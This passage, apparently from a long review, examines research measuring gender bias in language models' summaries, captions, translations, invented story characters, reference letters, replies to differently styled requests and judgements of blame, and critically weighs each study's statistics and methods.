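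The ranking of models in translation doesn't hold for summarisation. The model with the smallest stereotype gap in translation has the largest inclusion score, and the rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.6. However, the inclusion scores are too close to zero to rank reliably. In Steen and Markert's study, with 20 versions of each article, the upper ends of the 95% confidence intervals ranged from 0.03 to 0.11. The correlation therefore doesn't show that models which translate fairly summarise unfairly, but a buyer still couldn't use the WinoMT results to choose a summariser.

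The hallucination scores are hard to interpret. Under the original formula, which Mekky and colleagues report using, the score measures only how unevenly the invented people are split by gender. They describe it instead as a rate of invented names, and take Claude's 0.500 as a sign of weak factual reliability. A score of 0.500 means that every invented person whose gender the program could identify had the same gender, however many there were. *HALF* gives no counts, and a capable model writing a single sentence may invent very few people.

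### The same care needs in different words

A summary of someone's care record can't leave that person out, as a news summary can, so any bias has to appear in how the person is described. Rickman (2025) studied this in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, using real case notes from a London local authority on 617 older people. Rickman used Llama 3 to produce an opposite-gender version of each note, and left out notes that wouldn't make sense after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and pairs whose sentences didn't match in length. Four models then summarised both versions at six length limits, giving 29,616 summaries.

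The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference in sentiment, themes or individual words. Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma showed more differences than BART or T5, two models from 2019 that Rickman included for comparison. Gemma used about 5% more words for physical health and 8% more for mental health when the subject was a man. It called men "disabled" 18 times and women once, and it described men's histories or needs as "complex" more often (167 uses of the word, against 105 for women). In one pair of outputs, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" and the woman had "subsequent health complications".

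Gemma mostly left out or softened facts about women rather than inventing illnesses for men. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a term was missing from the original notes, 11 of them about women. Part of the difference may come from how the summaries open. Gemma often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing him. Under a tight length limit, the extra words leave less room for diagnoses.

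The published pairs are chosen examples and more dramatic than the overall differences of 5% and 8%. The study also didn't test whether social workers would act differently on the two versions. The risk is still more concrete than in news, because councils allocate care according to need and a reader who sees only the summary could underestimate a woman's need. The study found no gender bias in Llama 3's summaries, but this is weaker evidence because the same model had corrected and rewritten the notes it later summarised. Rickman also cites a study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 than in other models when it summarised Wikipedia text.

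Steen and Markert's inclusion score would miss nearly all of this. Both versions of a care summary mention their subject, so the score would be zero. Distinguishability could detect the difference but wouldn't show whose needs the model had played down.

### Captions, and pronouns for people in photographs

*Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) tested six open models that take both pictures and text. In the captioning task, a model described a photograph of one person in its own words. A caption counted as an error if it used a word for the wrong gender or words for both genders, and as correct if it used no gendered word.

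The second task came from VisoGender, a collection of photographs of people in 23 occupations. The researchers gave the model, for example, a photograph of a doctor with a stethoscope and the words "The doctor and", then checked whether it gave a higher probability to "his" or "her" as the next word. About a third of the test photographs showed one person with an object, and the rest showed two people, such as a doctor and a patient.

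The table gives the error rate on men minus the error rate on women, in percentage points. A negative number means a higher error rate on women.

| Model | Captions (COCO) | Captions (DCI) | Pronouns, one person | Pronouns, two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | −0.9 | 0.8 | −2.9 | −8.9 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | −0.1 | 0.8 | −27.5 | −45.4 |
| Idefics3 | −1.7 | −1.7 | −1.4 | −8.1 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | −0.1 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 35.9 |
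| InternVL3.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 | −4.3 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.2 | −0.8 | 2.9 | 3.6 |

No captioning gap reaches two points, and for three of the models the gap changes direction between the two sets of photographs. In the pronoun task, MiniCPM-o makes far more errors about women and Phi-3.5 far more about men, although both are almost perfectly even in captions. The comparison isn't fully controlled, since the tasks use different photographs and a caption can avoid an error by calling someone "a person". But that option is also a real difference between the tasks, because a model choosing between "his" and "her" doesn't have it.

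The researchers then added up to eight example photographs to the prompt, with captions or completed phrases, to show the model what kind of answer to give. When all the examples showed men, errors about women rose and errors about men stayed roughly level. Examples showing only women had the opposite effect. With eight examples in the two-person pronoun task, Qwen-VL got 85.5% of the women wrong after male examples and 9.7% after female ones. In captions, the largest such difference was for Phi-3.5, from 2.3% to 0.8%, and Qwen3-VL showed no effect.

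The popular method of choosing examples that resemble the new photograph didn't help, because the collection contained twice as many men as women and most of the chosen examples showed men. Standard measures of caption quality barely changed while the gender gap shifted, so a developer who checked only those measures would have missed the shift.

The same male or female examples had almost no effect when three of the models answered questions about photographs. Xiang and colleagues conclude that gendered examples change a model's bias only when its output uses gendered language. Question answering can still be biased without such examples: Phi-3.5's error rate was 6.4 points higher for photographs of men than for photographs of women when it was given none.

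### Copying gender and adding it

A task can show more gender bias even when its output must follow the source more closely. Translation is more constrained than summarization because a translator can't choose which people to mention and has no reason to invent any. Yet the eight models in *HALF* had stereotype gaps of 12 to 57 points when translating, depending on the model and language, while gender had almost no effect on whom their summaries mentioned.

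A better explanation is that the tasks differ in whether the output has to add gender information. An English summariser that reads "the doctor" and "her" can copy both. An Italian translation has to choose a gender for the word "doctor", which had none in English, and the stereotype affects that choice. Kappl's test with German nouns fits this account. In its Spanish translations, GPT-4o-mini nearly always kept the gender that the German noun showed. Google Translate often lost it, so a system may not use gender information even when the noun carries it.

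If the explanation is right, bias should also appear within English, wherever a model adds a gender that the source leaves out. *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 640 short English texts, mostly messages and notes, which GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote in a journalistic or humorous style. When the text referred to its main character as "he" or "she", the models got the gender wrong less than 5% of the time. When it used "they" or no pronoun, they often added a gender, and the additions followed stereotypes, with "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. For neutral descriptions such as "healthcare worker", they chose "he" more often than "she". In rewriting one text about a social worker of unstated gender, Gemini added the phrase "the nice lady".

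English grammar did not require the models to add gender. They could have kept "the social worker", and in some texts they did use neutral wording. A language that forces a choice of gender makes the bias unavoidable, but a model may also add gender simply because a lively news story or joke usually contains a "he" or "she".

Some of the additions in *ProText* are less clearly mistakes. The models added gender most often to people with titles or family terms, and changing "they" to "she" for a "Mrs Thompson" counts against a model even though the title points to a woman. Jobs, which had the lowest rates, give clearer evidence because "nurse" states no gender. The models also sometimes removed gender, turning a male florist or hairdresser into "they", but Kotek and colleagues never saw this happen to someone whose gender matched the stereotype.

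A test of summaries therefore needs to score gender copied from the source separately from gender the model adds. Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025) do this for meeting summaries in *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*. A "gender mistake" contradicts the transcript about a participant's gender, while a "gender assumption" assigns a gender that the transcript leaves open. Their summaries cover many languages, so summarizing the same meeting can require choosing a gender in Spanish but not in Turkish.

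Neither score would have flagged the bias in Gemma's care summaries. The notes stated each person's gender, but the summaries differed by gender in which illnesses they named and how plainly they described them. A source that states the person's gender does not prevent this kind of bias, because a model can treat women and men differently only when the source indicates their gender.

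## Whom do models invent when no gender is given?

A request for a story about a bear or a surgeon usually doesn't specify the character's gender. Any gender is then acceptable, so a tester can only estimate the model's prior by counting the characters' genders across many stories.

That estimate has a margin of error. If a share $p$ of $n$ stories has a female main character, the 95% margin is roughly

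$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a share near one half, the 95% margin of error is 22 percentage points with 20 stories and 11 points with 75. The overall share also depends on which characters the tester asks for, and adding more stories doesn't fix that. A model that makes every nurse a woman and every carpenter a man looks perfectly balanced if the test has equal numbers of nurses and carpenters.

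### Talking animals

In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) of the University of Washington asked six models to complete a story in up to three sentences. One version of the story began "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving". The animal calls itself "I", so the opening contains no gender cue. The researchers used seven animals, four settings and two or three levels of randomness per model. They collected 50 stories for each combination, or 23,800 in all, and used a program to find the pronouns that referred to the animal.

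The last column of the table is calculated from the others and leaves out animals without a gender.

| | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
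| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

Only 513 stories had a female animal, and just over half of those animals were cats. Bears were female in 8 of 3,400 stories. The setting and the level of randomness made little difference.

The human figures come from 1,327 people who completed nearly the same opening for The Pudding, a data journalism outlet. They saw only the river version, so the fairest comparison is with the models' river stories. Of those, 31.6% had a male animal and 2.8% had a female one. By that comparison, people were about five times as likely as the models to imagine a female animal. The paper's figure of six times uses all four settings.

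Published children's books are also unbalanced, but less so. For The Pudding's *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), Walsh and three journalists read about 300 popular picture books and recorded the gender of more than 800 animals. Of these, 66.1% were "he" and 31.3% were "she", so about 32% of the gendered animals were female. That count includes every animal that matters to the plot, and female leads may be rarer. Florida State University's *From Peter Rabbit to Curious George* (2011) found that only one winner of the Caldecott award for picture books between 1938 and 2000 had a central female animal and no central male animal.

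Finkley and colleagues argue that neutral wording makes the bias worse because it hides how few of the remaining characters are female. Their comparison with people supports this argument, since the models wrote more gender-neutral animals than people did and far fewer female ones. However, the differences between models don't fit it. OLMo 3 wrote the most gender-neutral animals, yet it had the second-highest share of female animals and the most even split between male and female among those with a gender. GPT-5.1 wrote the fewest gender-neutral animals and had one of the lowest shares of female animals.

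The source of the neutrality is also unclear. In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh hypothesizes that AI companies use neutral wording to avoid gender bias. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) gives this some indirect support. When asked to link physical traits to a gender, some models declined to answer, and nearly all of these had received further training as assistants. Their counterparts without this training hardly ever declined.

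But English also lets a writer call any animal "it". The models used a neutral pronoun, almost always "it", in 38.2% of stories, while people used "it" in 17% and "they" in 3%. The models avoided pronouns less often than people did, repeating the animal's name instead in 19% of stories, compared with 26% for people.

### Children's stories and psychological stereotypes

Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, asked whether a character trait changes the gender balance of a story. They collected 148,082 short stories from two OpenAI models and three DeepSeek-R1 models of different sizes. They prompted the models for a simple story that a child could understand. They used this prompt alone for 28,668 stories and added one, two or six attributes to it for the rest.

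Of the 28 attributes, psychologists have linked 12, such as assertiveness, to stereotypes of men and 12, such as empathy, to stereotypes of women. The other four had no link to gender, and three of those concerned only the ending of the story.

The researchers counted gendered words and names in each story, using a list of 14,255. If $C$ is each gender's share of those words, then

$$\text{Gap} = C_{\text{male}} - C_{\text{female}}$$

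They treat 0 as ideal. The last two columns show how much a trait changed the gap from the model's figure for stories without one.

| Model | Gap, no attribute | Gap, one attribute | Shift, feminine trait | Shift, masculine trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | −0.057 | 0.175 | +0.029 | +0.063 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.426 | 0.234 | −0.127 | +0.070 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.386 | 0.150 | −0.225 | +0.144 |
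| GPT-4o mini | 0.468 | 0.281 | −0.129 | +0.055 |
| GPT-4o | 0.432 | 0.283 | −0.206 | +0.097 |

When the prompt named no attribute, about 72% of the gendered words in GPT-4o's stories were male (a gap of 0.432). Four of the five models had a similar male skew. In those four, feminine traits in the prompt moved the stories towards women, and masculine traits moved them further towards men.

The directions of these effects are more trustworthy than their sizes, because some of the published figures are inconsistent. For DeepSeek-R1 7B, the gap is close to zero with both kinds of trait, yet it averages 0.175 over all one-attribute stories. The stereotypes are also fairly weak in single stories. The gap moved in the direction that the psychological literature predicts 60.1% of the time, against 50% by chance.

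Models tended to generate more female words for positive traits, even when the stereotype was masculine. Masoudian and colleagues link this to people's known tendency to view women more favourably than men.

Their score describes a whole story, not its main character, so a story about a girl, her father and her two brothers could easily count as mostly male. It also can't show which character was the assertive one.

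### People with jobs are mostly women

When a prompt names an occupation, the skew often reverses toward women. In *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, Spillner (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 27 stories about a day in the life of someone in each of 66 professions, half of which are stereotyped as men's. The main character was a woman in 1,171 stories and a man in 609.

In nearly all the professions stereotyped as women's, every main character was a woman. Among the professions stereotyped as men's, carpenters and butchers were mostly men, pilots and professors were split about evenly between men and women, and doctors, lawyers and astronauts were women in at least 80% of stories.

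Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, found the same surplus in ten newer models, including GPT-4o. They asked each model for the opening of a story that gave the main character's full name, and inferred gender from the name. Each model wrote 75 stories for each of 106 occupations. Women typically made up between 65% and just over 80% of the characters, depending on the model. Women held at least 80% of the roles in 35 occupations, and men in only five.

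Although the models' stories had more women across occupations, the order of the occupations still followed stereotypes. Chen and colleagues ranked the jobs from most female to most male in each model's stories, then compared that ranking with two others using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement with people's ratings of how masculine or feminine each job seems ranged from 0.46 to 0.74. Agreement with US employment figures was lower for every model, ranging from 0.34 to 0.66.

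*More of the Same* (Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2025) found more women than men across occupations in generated personas and biographies too. But in the stories about 25 occupations tested in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025), the genders differed by only about 2%, with women again more often in the majority.

Models do not always invent more women than men when a prompt names a role. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* covers household tasks as well as jobs. In it, five general-purpose models' direct answers averaged 44% male, but the people in their media texts were 66% male. For cooks, the male share rose from 16% to 79%. The shift was concentrated in some local languages, especially Hindi and Yoruba, so it may have as much to do with language as with the kind of text.

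### Does training produce the surplus?

Chen and colleagues suspect that the surplus comes from the training that turns a model into a helpful assistant. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model without that training, made 82.0% of its main characters men. But it is also much older and learned from different text, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, ran a better test by following one model, OLMo 3 7B, through its training. They compared the base model, which has only been trained to continue text, with versions saved after each of three later stages: training on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then on tasks whose answers a program can check. The four versions wrote 9,600 narratives about people in 15 occupations, from prompts that didn't specify gender.

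The odds of a woman (the number of women divided by the number of men) were 2.31 times the base model's after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. The statistical model behind these figures has a simple form. If $p$ is the probability that the character is a woman, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{stage} + \text{occupation} + \text{other factors}$$

Because the stage multiplies the odds of a woman by the same factor for every job, it raises the share of women without changing the order of the jobs. Suppose women were 5%, 50% and 90% of the people the base model invented for three jobs. Multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise these shares to about 14%, 76% and 97%. Most people in the first job would still be men, and almost everyone in the last would be a woman.

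The results support part of Chen and colleagues' explanation. Later training increased the share of women, but for nearly all of 84 candidate occupations, that share was already higher in the base model's output than in the US workforce. The base model also needed a differently worded prompt, which may account for some of the increase between it and the first later version. The uncertainty ranges for the three later versions overlap heavily, so the rise from each version to the next is less certain than their difference from the base model.

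The example answers used in the first stage don't explain the change. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones in that data, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men. So it is still unknown what in the training produced the extra women. The evidence doesn't show that it was "safety training", because none of the three stages isolates examples meant to reduce bias.

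### One model, opposite skews

GPT-4o makes animals mostly male and professionals mostly female, so differences between models can't explain the contrast. It wrote roughly 14 male animals for every female one, and its simple children's stories leaned male, but most of the people it invented for the occupations Chen and colleagues studied were women. After its full training, OLMo 3 7B also favoured women in stories about work, but its gendered animals were still mostly male.

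The prompts differ in several ways. One explanation is that developers have worked on the familiar problem of gender stereotypes about doctors and nurses, and that this work doesn't affect characters without a job. When they chose animals, Finkley and colleagues assumed that developers had almost certainly adjusted their models for stories about people at work but not for stories about talking bears. The explanation fits the results, but outsiders can't check it for commercial models.

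The form of the request may matter too. Chen and colleagues asked for a full name, which usually reveals a gender, while a three-sentence story about a pig can easily leave gender out. That could explain why the animals were so often neutral, but not why the gendered ones were nearly all male. A direct test would keep the wording fixed and change only the character, for example from "the bear" to "the doctor" to "the bear, who is a doctor", but none of these studies did that.

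The animal stories have a stronger masculine default than translation does. Of the animals with a gender, 95% were male, while TowerInstruct used the masculine for about 75% of people of unstated gender in WinoMT. Stories about work often default to the feminine instead, but the stereotypes remain. A story model that defaults to the feminine still makes carpenters male, just as a translation system that defaults to the masculine still makes nurses female. The ranking of jobs by how often they are given to women therefore carries over from translation to these stories, but the overall direction of the bias often does not.

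### What mix should a model aim for?

Masoudian and colleagues treat equal shares of male and female words as the ideal. Finkley and colleagues want a more even spread that also includes non-binary and ambiguous characters, and they ask developers not to treat neutrality as the goal. Equal shares are attractive in fiction because a story about an invented person makes no claim about the workforce that could be wrong.

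Gadhia and colleagues, like van der Linden and colleagues, use US employment figures only as a reference point. A real-world standard hardly makes sense for animal characters, because there are no comparable figures for them. Human writing is also a poor target, because a model that matched The Pudding's respondents would make three-quarters of its gendered animals male.

Census figures are a more useful benchmark for non-binary characters. In the stories examined in *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), women were slightly over-represented, but non-binary characters appeared at only about a tenth of the rate of non-binary people in the US population.

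A third possible aim is variety. The Pudding ends with the hope that animal characters are becoming "weirder, wilder, and less predictable", which is a different wish from wanting half of them to be female. If all cats were girls and all bears were boys, the total could be perfectly equal and every character predictable. One simple measure of variety is the chance that two stories about the same role have main characters of different genders. If a share $p$ of the characters in that role are women, the chance is

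$$2p(1-p)$$

The chance that two characters with the same profession differ in gender peaks at 50% when the profession is evenly split and falls to 0 when everyone in it has the same gender. Spillner reports that men's share of characters in GPT-3.5's stories averaged 0.34 across professions, with a standard deviation of 0.39. These figures imply an average chance of only about 14%, compared with 45% if every profession had the same 34% share of men. The stories therefore had more women than men and, on average, very little gender variety within a profession.

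Chen and colleagues acknowledge that overrepresenting women might challenge stereotypes in male-dominated fields, though they worry that it could create new ones. The case for overrepresenting women is stronger for astronauts than for nurses, because a model that makes every nurse a woman reinforces an old stereotype.

The World Bank-led team behind the four-country study thinks that measurement can't settle what gender balance models should aim for. Matching local opinion preserves local stereotypes, but tuning a model for balance imposes its developers' values. The team leaves the choice to policymakers, the communities affected and the organisations that deploy the models. The choice makes little difference for the animal stories, because 2% female characters is too few by any of these standards. It matters much more for stories about work, where an equal split can be far from the actual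 shares of men and women in the workforce.

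## Are women and men described, judged and answered differently?

A model can treat women and men unequally even when it gets every pronoun right, as in Gemma's care summaries. Gender can also affect how a model praises someone in a letter, whom it blames for a quarrel and how it answers a user's question.

Researchers test for these differences with minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ only in the person's gender. They need many pairs because a model that samples its words would write two different letters even about the same person. To measure tone, some count words from a list, such as "leader" or "kind". Others train a classifier to label each sentence, or have a second language model rate the whole reply. If the task produces a verdict or rating, they can compare the answers directly.

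### Reference letters

Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test of this kind in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*. They made male and female versions of Wikipedia biographies and asked ChatGPT and Alpaca, an early open model, for reference letters based on them. They analysed 6,028 letters from ChatGPT and 4,228 from Alpaca.

Classifiers labelled whether each sentence was formal, whether it was positive, and whether it presented the person as agentic (assertive and influential) or communal (caring and cooperative). Given the same biography for a man and a woman, ChatGPT wrote that the man was "a true original" and that the woman was "able to collaborate well with others".

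The paper reports each difference as a $t$ statistic, which grows with the number of letters as well as with the size of the gap. If half the letters were about each gender, with $n$ letters per gender, the gap in standard deviations is roughly

$$d = t\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

A positive number in the table means a higher score for men.

| | ChatGPT, $t$ | ChatGPT, $d$ | Alpaca, $t$ | Alpaca, $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
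| Formality | 1.48 | 0.04 | 3.04 | 0.09 |
| Positivity | 5.93 | 0.15 | 1.47 | 0.05 |
| Agency | 10.47 | 0.27 | 8.42 | 0.26 |

Wan and colleagues report bias on all three measures, but they treat results as significant at the 10% level. At the usual 5% level, ChatGPT's formality gap and Alpaca's positivity gap are not significant. The agency gap is clear in both models, though modest. With $d$ at 0.27, a randomly chosen letter about a man would be more agentic than a randomly chosen letter about a woman roughly 58% of the time.

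Wan and colleagues' tests don't support their further conclusion that the models amplify gender bias in the details they invent. The researchers checked whether invented sentences about men scored higher than the full letters, and whether invented sentences about women scored lower. In all six comparisons, one gender has a tiny p-value and the other has a p-value of 0.99 or 1.00, which in a one-sided test means the difference was in the opposite direction from the one predicted. ChatGPT's invented sentences, for example, were less agentic than the full letters for both women and men. To show amplification, the researchers would need to find a wider gender gap in the invented sentences than in the full letters.

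The agency classifier was another weakness. Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, found that it labelled only 66.5% of sentences correctly. They built one that was 91.7% accurate and applied it to biographies, professor reviews and reference letters written by ChatGPT, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. All three models tended to use more agentic language for men than for women.

Their score subtracts the percentage of communal sentences from the percentage of agentic ones. In the examples they break down by race, men scored 2.4 to 10.9 points higher than women. Every sentence counts as one or the other, so men got about one to five more agentic sentences per hundred. Descriptions also differed by race, and in reviews by ChatGPT and Llama 3, those of Black women were the least agentic of any group.

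Wan and Chang argue that models are more biased than human writers. But they had no human-written reference letters, so they compared their new letters with the 2023 ones, which models had also written. The 2023 letters showed less bias, but they were based on full biographies and the new ones on much shorter prompts. The difference may instead mean that a model relies less on gender when it has more facts.

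Newer evidence shows a smaller gender gap when prompts are neutral. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a model wrote essays about people from their biographies, 400 for each gender. With a neutral prompt, the average share of agentic sentences was 61.0% for men and 59.1% for women. This gap of about 0.12 standard deviations is less than half the gap found for ChatGPT in 2023. A deliberately biased prompt cut the women's share to 28.8% and left the men's almost unchanged at 63.1%.

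*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found no broad gender difference in the length of German résumés or in their number of agentic and communal words. But word counts are a crude measure, since word lists classified fewer than half of the sentences correctly in Wan and Chang's English test. Neither newer study repeated the original letters, so the smaller gaps could be due to the type of document as well as to better models.

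### Replies to different ways of writing

The way people phrase a request can also hint at their gender. Studies of English have found that women on average use more hedges ("maybe", "I think"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), collective words ("we", "our") and expressive adjectives ("lovely"). In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) tested whether these differences affect the replies people get.

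Two researchers from Johns Hopkins University took 427 real requests to chatbots: 200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request in a style associated with women and in a style associated with men. One request for a cover letter became "Compose an opening cover letter for a sailing instructor" in the men's style and began "I was just thinking, maybe we could work together" in the women's style.

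They sent both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a small Llama model. To measure formality, they used a score based on parts of speech. If $A$ is the percentage of words that are nouns, adjectives, prepositions or articles, and $B$ is the percentage that are pronouns, verbs, adverbs or interjections, then

$$F = \frac{A - B + 100}{2}$$

The table shows the averages for GPT-4. The school-grade figures, which estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs, come from a second run in which each request also included a name.

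| GPT-4's replies | Women-associated style | Men-associated style |
|---|---|---|
| Formality, emails | 60.2 | 63.1 |
| Formality, job applications | 66.0 | 67.7 |
| School grade, emails | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| School grade, job applications | 13.3 | 13.7 |

These differences are statistically significant but small. A 2.9-point gap in formality equals moving about three words in every hundred from the second group to the first, and the grade levels differ by less than half a year. The other models also tended to write plainer text for the women-associated requests, though not on every measure. Politeness didn't differ significantly in GPT-4's replies.

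In the second run, Van Koevering and Field added "Sign off as" and a common man's or woman's name, but the name had no significant effect. A test that swapped only names would therefore have found no bias, and a man who hedges would also get the plainer email.

The rewriting probably exaggerates the effect, since human raters gave the women-associated requests 3.35 out of 5 for realism, compared with 4.33 for the men-associated ones and 4.37 for real requests. The replies may also differ in formality simply because some open with chatty remarks before the draft, as the answer to "Let's compose an email together" does in the paper's example. If the formality score covers those remarks, it can fall even when the email itself is no less formal.

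It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from mirroring, in which a model copies the user's style. In a trade-press interview, *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026), Van Koevering puts mirroring at a third or less. That figure means the complexity of the request explained at most a third of the variation among all replies. Most of that variation is unrelated to the two styles, so even a weak link between the complexity of the request and the reply could account for much of the small gap between them. A stricter test would include style and complexity in one regression and check whether style still mattered.

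Van Koevering also told Dunham that, when asked about competence and authority, an AI judge chose the outputs associated with men "most of the time". On competence, the paper records 25 wins for the men's style, 11 for the women's and 67 ties, so that claim holds only if ties are excluded.

Gender can affect answers more directly when users ask about themselves. In *Where Should I Study?* (2025), Llama and Gemma recommended university courses that matched men's stated interests better than women's. They steered women towards social policy, even when the request emphasised a strong engineering background. Gemma's recommendations matched transgender users' interests least well.

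### Blame for the same behaviour

When users describe their own bad behaviour, men tend to get harsher replies than women. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presented GAMA-Bench, which contains 1,298 conflicts, each with a male and a female version. In one, the user runs a small beekeeping project with a partner, has diverted the money meant for the bees' winter sugar and asks whether that was reasonable.

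Language models drafted the conflicts with placeholders for the people, and other models rejected drafts that hinted at gender. The researchers added gender only at the end. Ten models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then answered both versions, and Gemini 3 Pro scored the replies. The table shows the average score for men minus the average for women.

| Measure | Intimate conflicts | Public conflicts |
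|---|---|---|
| Punitive words per reply | +3.3 | +1.2 |
| Sympathetic or mitigating words per reply | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Severity rating (1 to 5) | +0.40 | +0.04 |
| Share of reply showing empathy for the user | −9 points | −4 points |
| Share of reply instructing or accusing the user | +14 points | +9 points |
| Rate of putting full blame on the user | +23 points | +6 points |

In the intimate conflicts, all ten models put full blame on men more often than on women. The gap ranged from 7.5 points for Kimi-2.5 to 37.4 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro. It generally narrowed as the behaviour got worse.

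An AI scorer might have the same bias and rate the same words as harsher when they are addressed to a man. Si and colleagues therefore had three people compare 200 pairs of replies without knowing the user's gender. The scorer matched their majority judgement 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the measure. Replacing the scorer with GPT-5.4 gave differences in the same direction in 97.5% of comparisons.

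But the two columns measure different things. Only the user's gender changes in the public conflicts, while the partner's changes too in the intimate ones, so a man has wronged his girlfriend and a woman has wronged her boyfriend. The 23-point gap could come from leniency towards women who behave badly, extra concern for women who are wronged, or both.

### The gender of the person harmed

*Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) separated these two effects using 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of a male or female poster and a male or female other person. Four models then judged the poster.

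The first two columns show how making each person a woman changed the odds that the poster was blamed. The last column shows the share of all paired comparisons in which the verdict shifted in favour of women, minus the share in which it shifted against them.

| Model | Poster is a woman | Other person is a woman | Net shift in favour of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | × 0.65 | × 9.2 | 4.8% |
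| Llama 3.1 70B | × 0.48 | × 8.1 | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | × 0.74 | × 3.5 | 1.7% |
| Qwen 32B | × 0.91 | × 2.7 | 5.2% |

The models were somewhat more lenient towards women who posted, but much harsher on posters when the other person was a woman. The large multipliers are compatible with small net shifts because most posts had a clear answer. If a poster has a 1% chance of being blamed, multiplying the odds by 9.2 raises the chance only to about 8.5%.

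Changing one person's gender can also turn a same-sex couple into a mixed-sex one. When Sharma and colleagues kept only conflicts outside romantic relationships, the odds of blame were still about 2 to 4 times higher when the second person in the conflict was female. Much of GAMA-Bench's intimate gap may therefore come from the girlfriend's gender rather than the man's, which would help explain why the public gap is smaller.

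### Ten models from nine vendors

A replication published in September 2026 also varied the gender of the person harmed. It repeated two experiments from *Surprising gender biases in GPT* (Fulgu and Capraro, 2024), not GAMA-Bench. In the 2024 study, GPT models often attributed stereotypically masculine sentences, such as a misspelt one about loving football, to female writers. GPT-4 also found it more acceptable to abuse a man than a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. GPT-4 showed no such gap when the act was torture, or when it was asked directly to rank moral violations.

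Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, ran both experiments on ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026. In the first, they asked the models to imagine who wrote childlike sentences such as "My favorit toy is my doll Molly!" Mistral Small 4 went against the stereotype for about 39% of masculine sentences and 16% of feminine ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for about 1% and 31%. Two models showed a significant difference in the same direction as the earlier GPT models, three showed one in the opposite direction, and five showed no significant difference.

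In the second experiment, each model rated its agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), that an act of violence was acceptable to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The researchers asked each question 50 times. The table shows the average ratings for the seven models whose answers varied.

| Model | Abuse a woman | Abuse a man | Torture a woman | Torture a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
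| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 5.08 | 6.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.87 | 7.00 | 6.74 | 7.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.32 | 7.00 | 6.94 | 6.98 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4.12 | 4.78 | 4.84 | 6.20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 5.10 |

The gap ranges from about a quarter of a point for abuse in Claude Fable 5 to six points in Qwen3.6. Wherever the gender gap was significant in this experiment, the models treated violence against men as more acceptable than violence against women. The direction of the gap differed between models only on the sentences.

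The other three models showed no gap because each gave the same answer every time. Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot always answered 1, and DeepSeek V4-Flash always answered 7. This is weak evidence that they are unbiased, since the scale has no room beyond 1 or 7 to show a difference. Gemini refused to answer eight times and Claude Fable 5 sixteen times, always when the victim was a woman.

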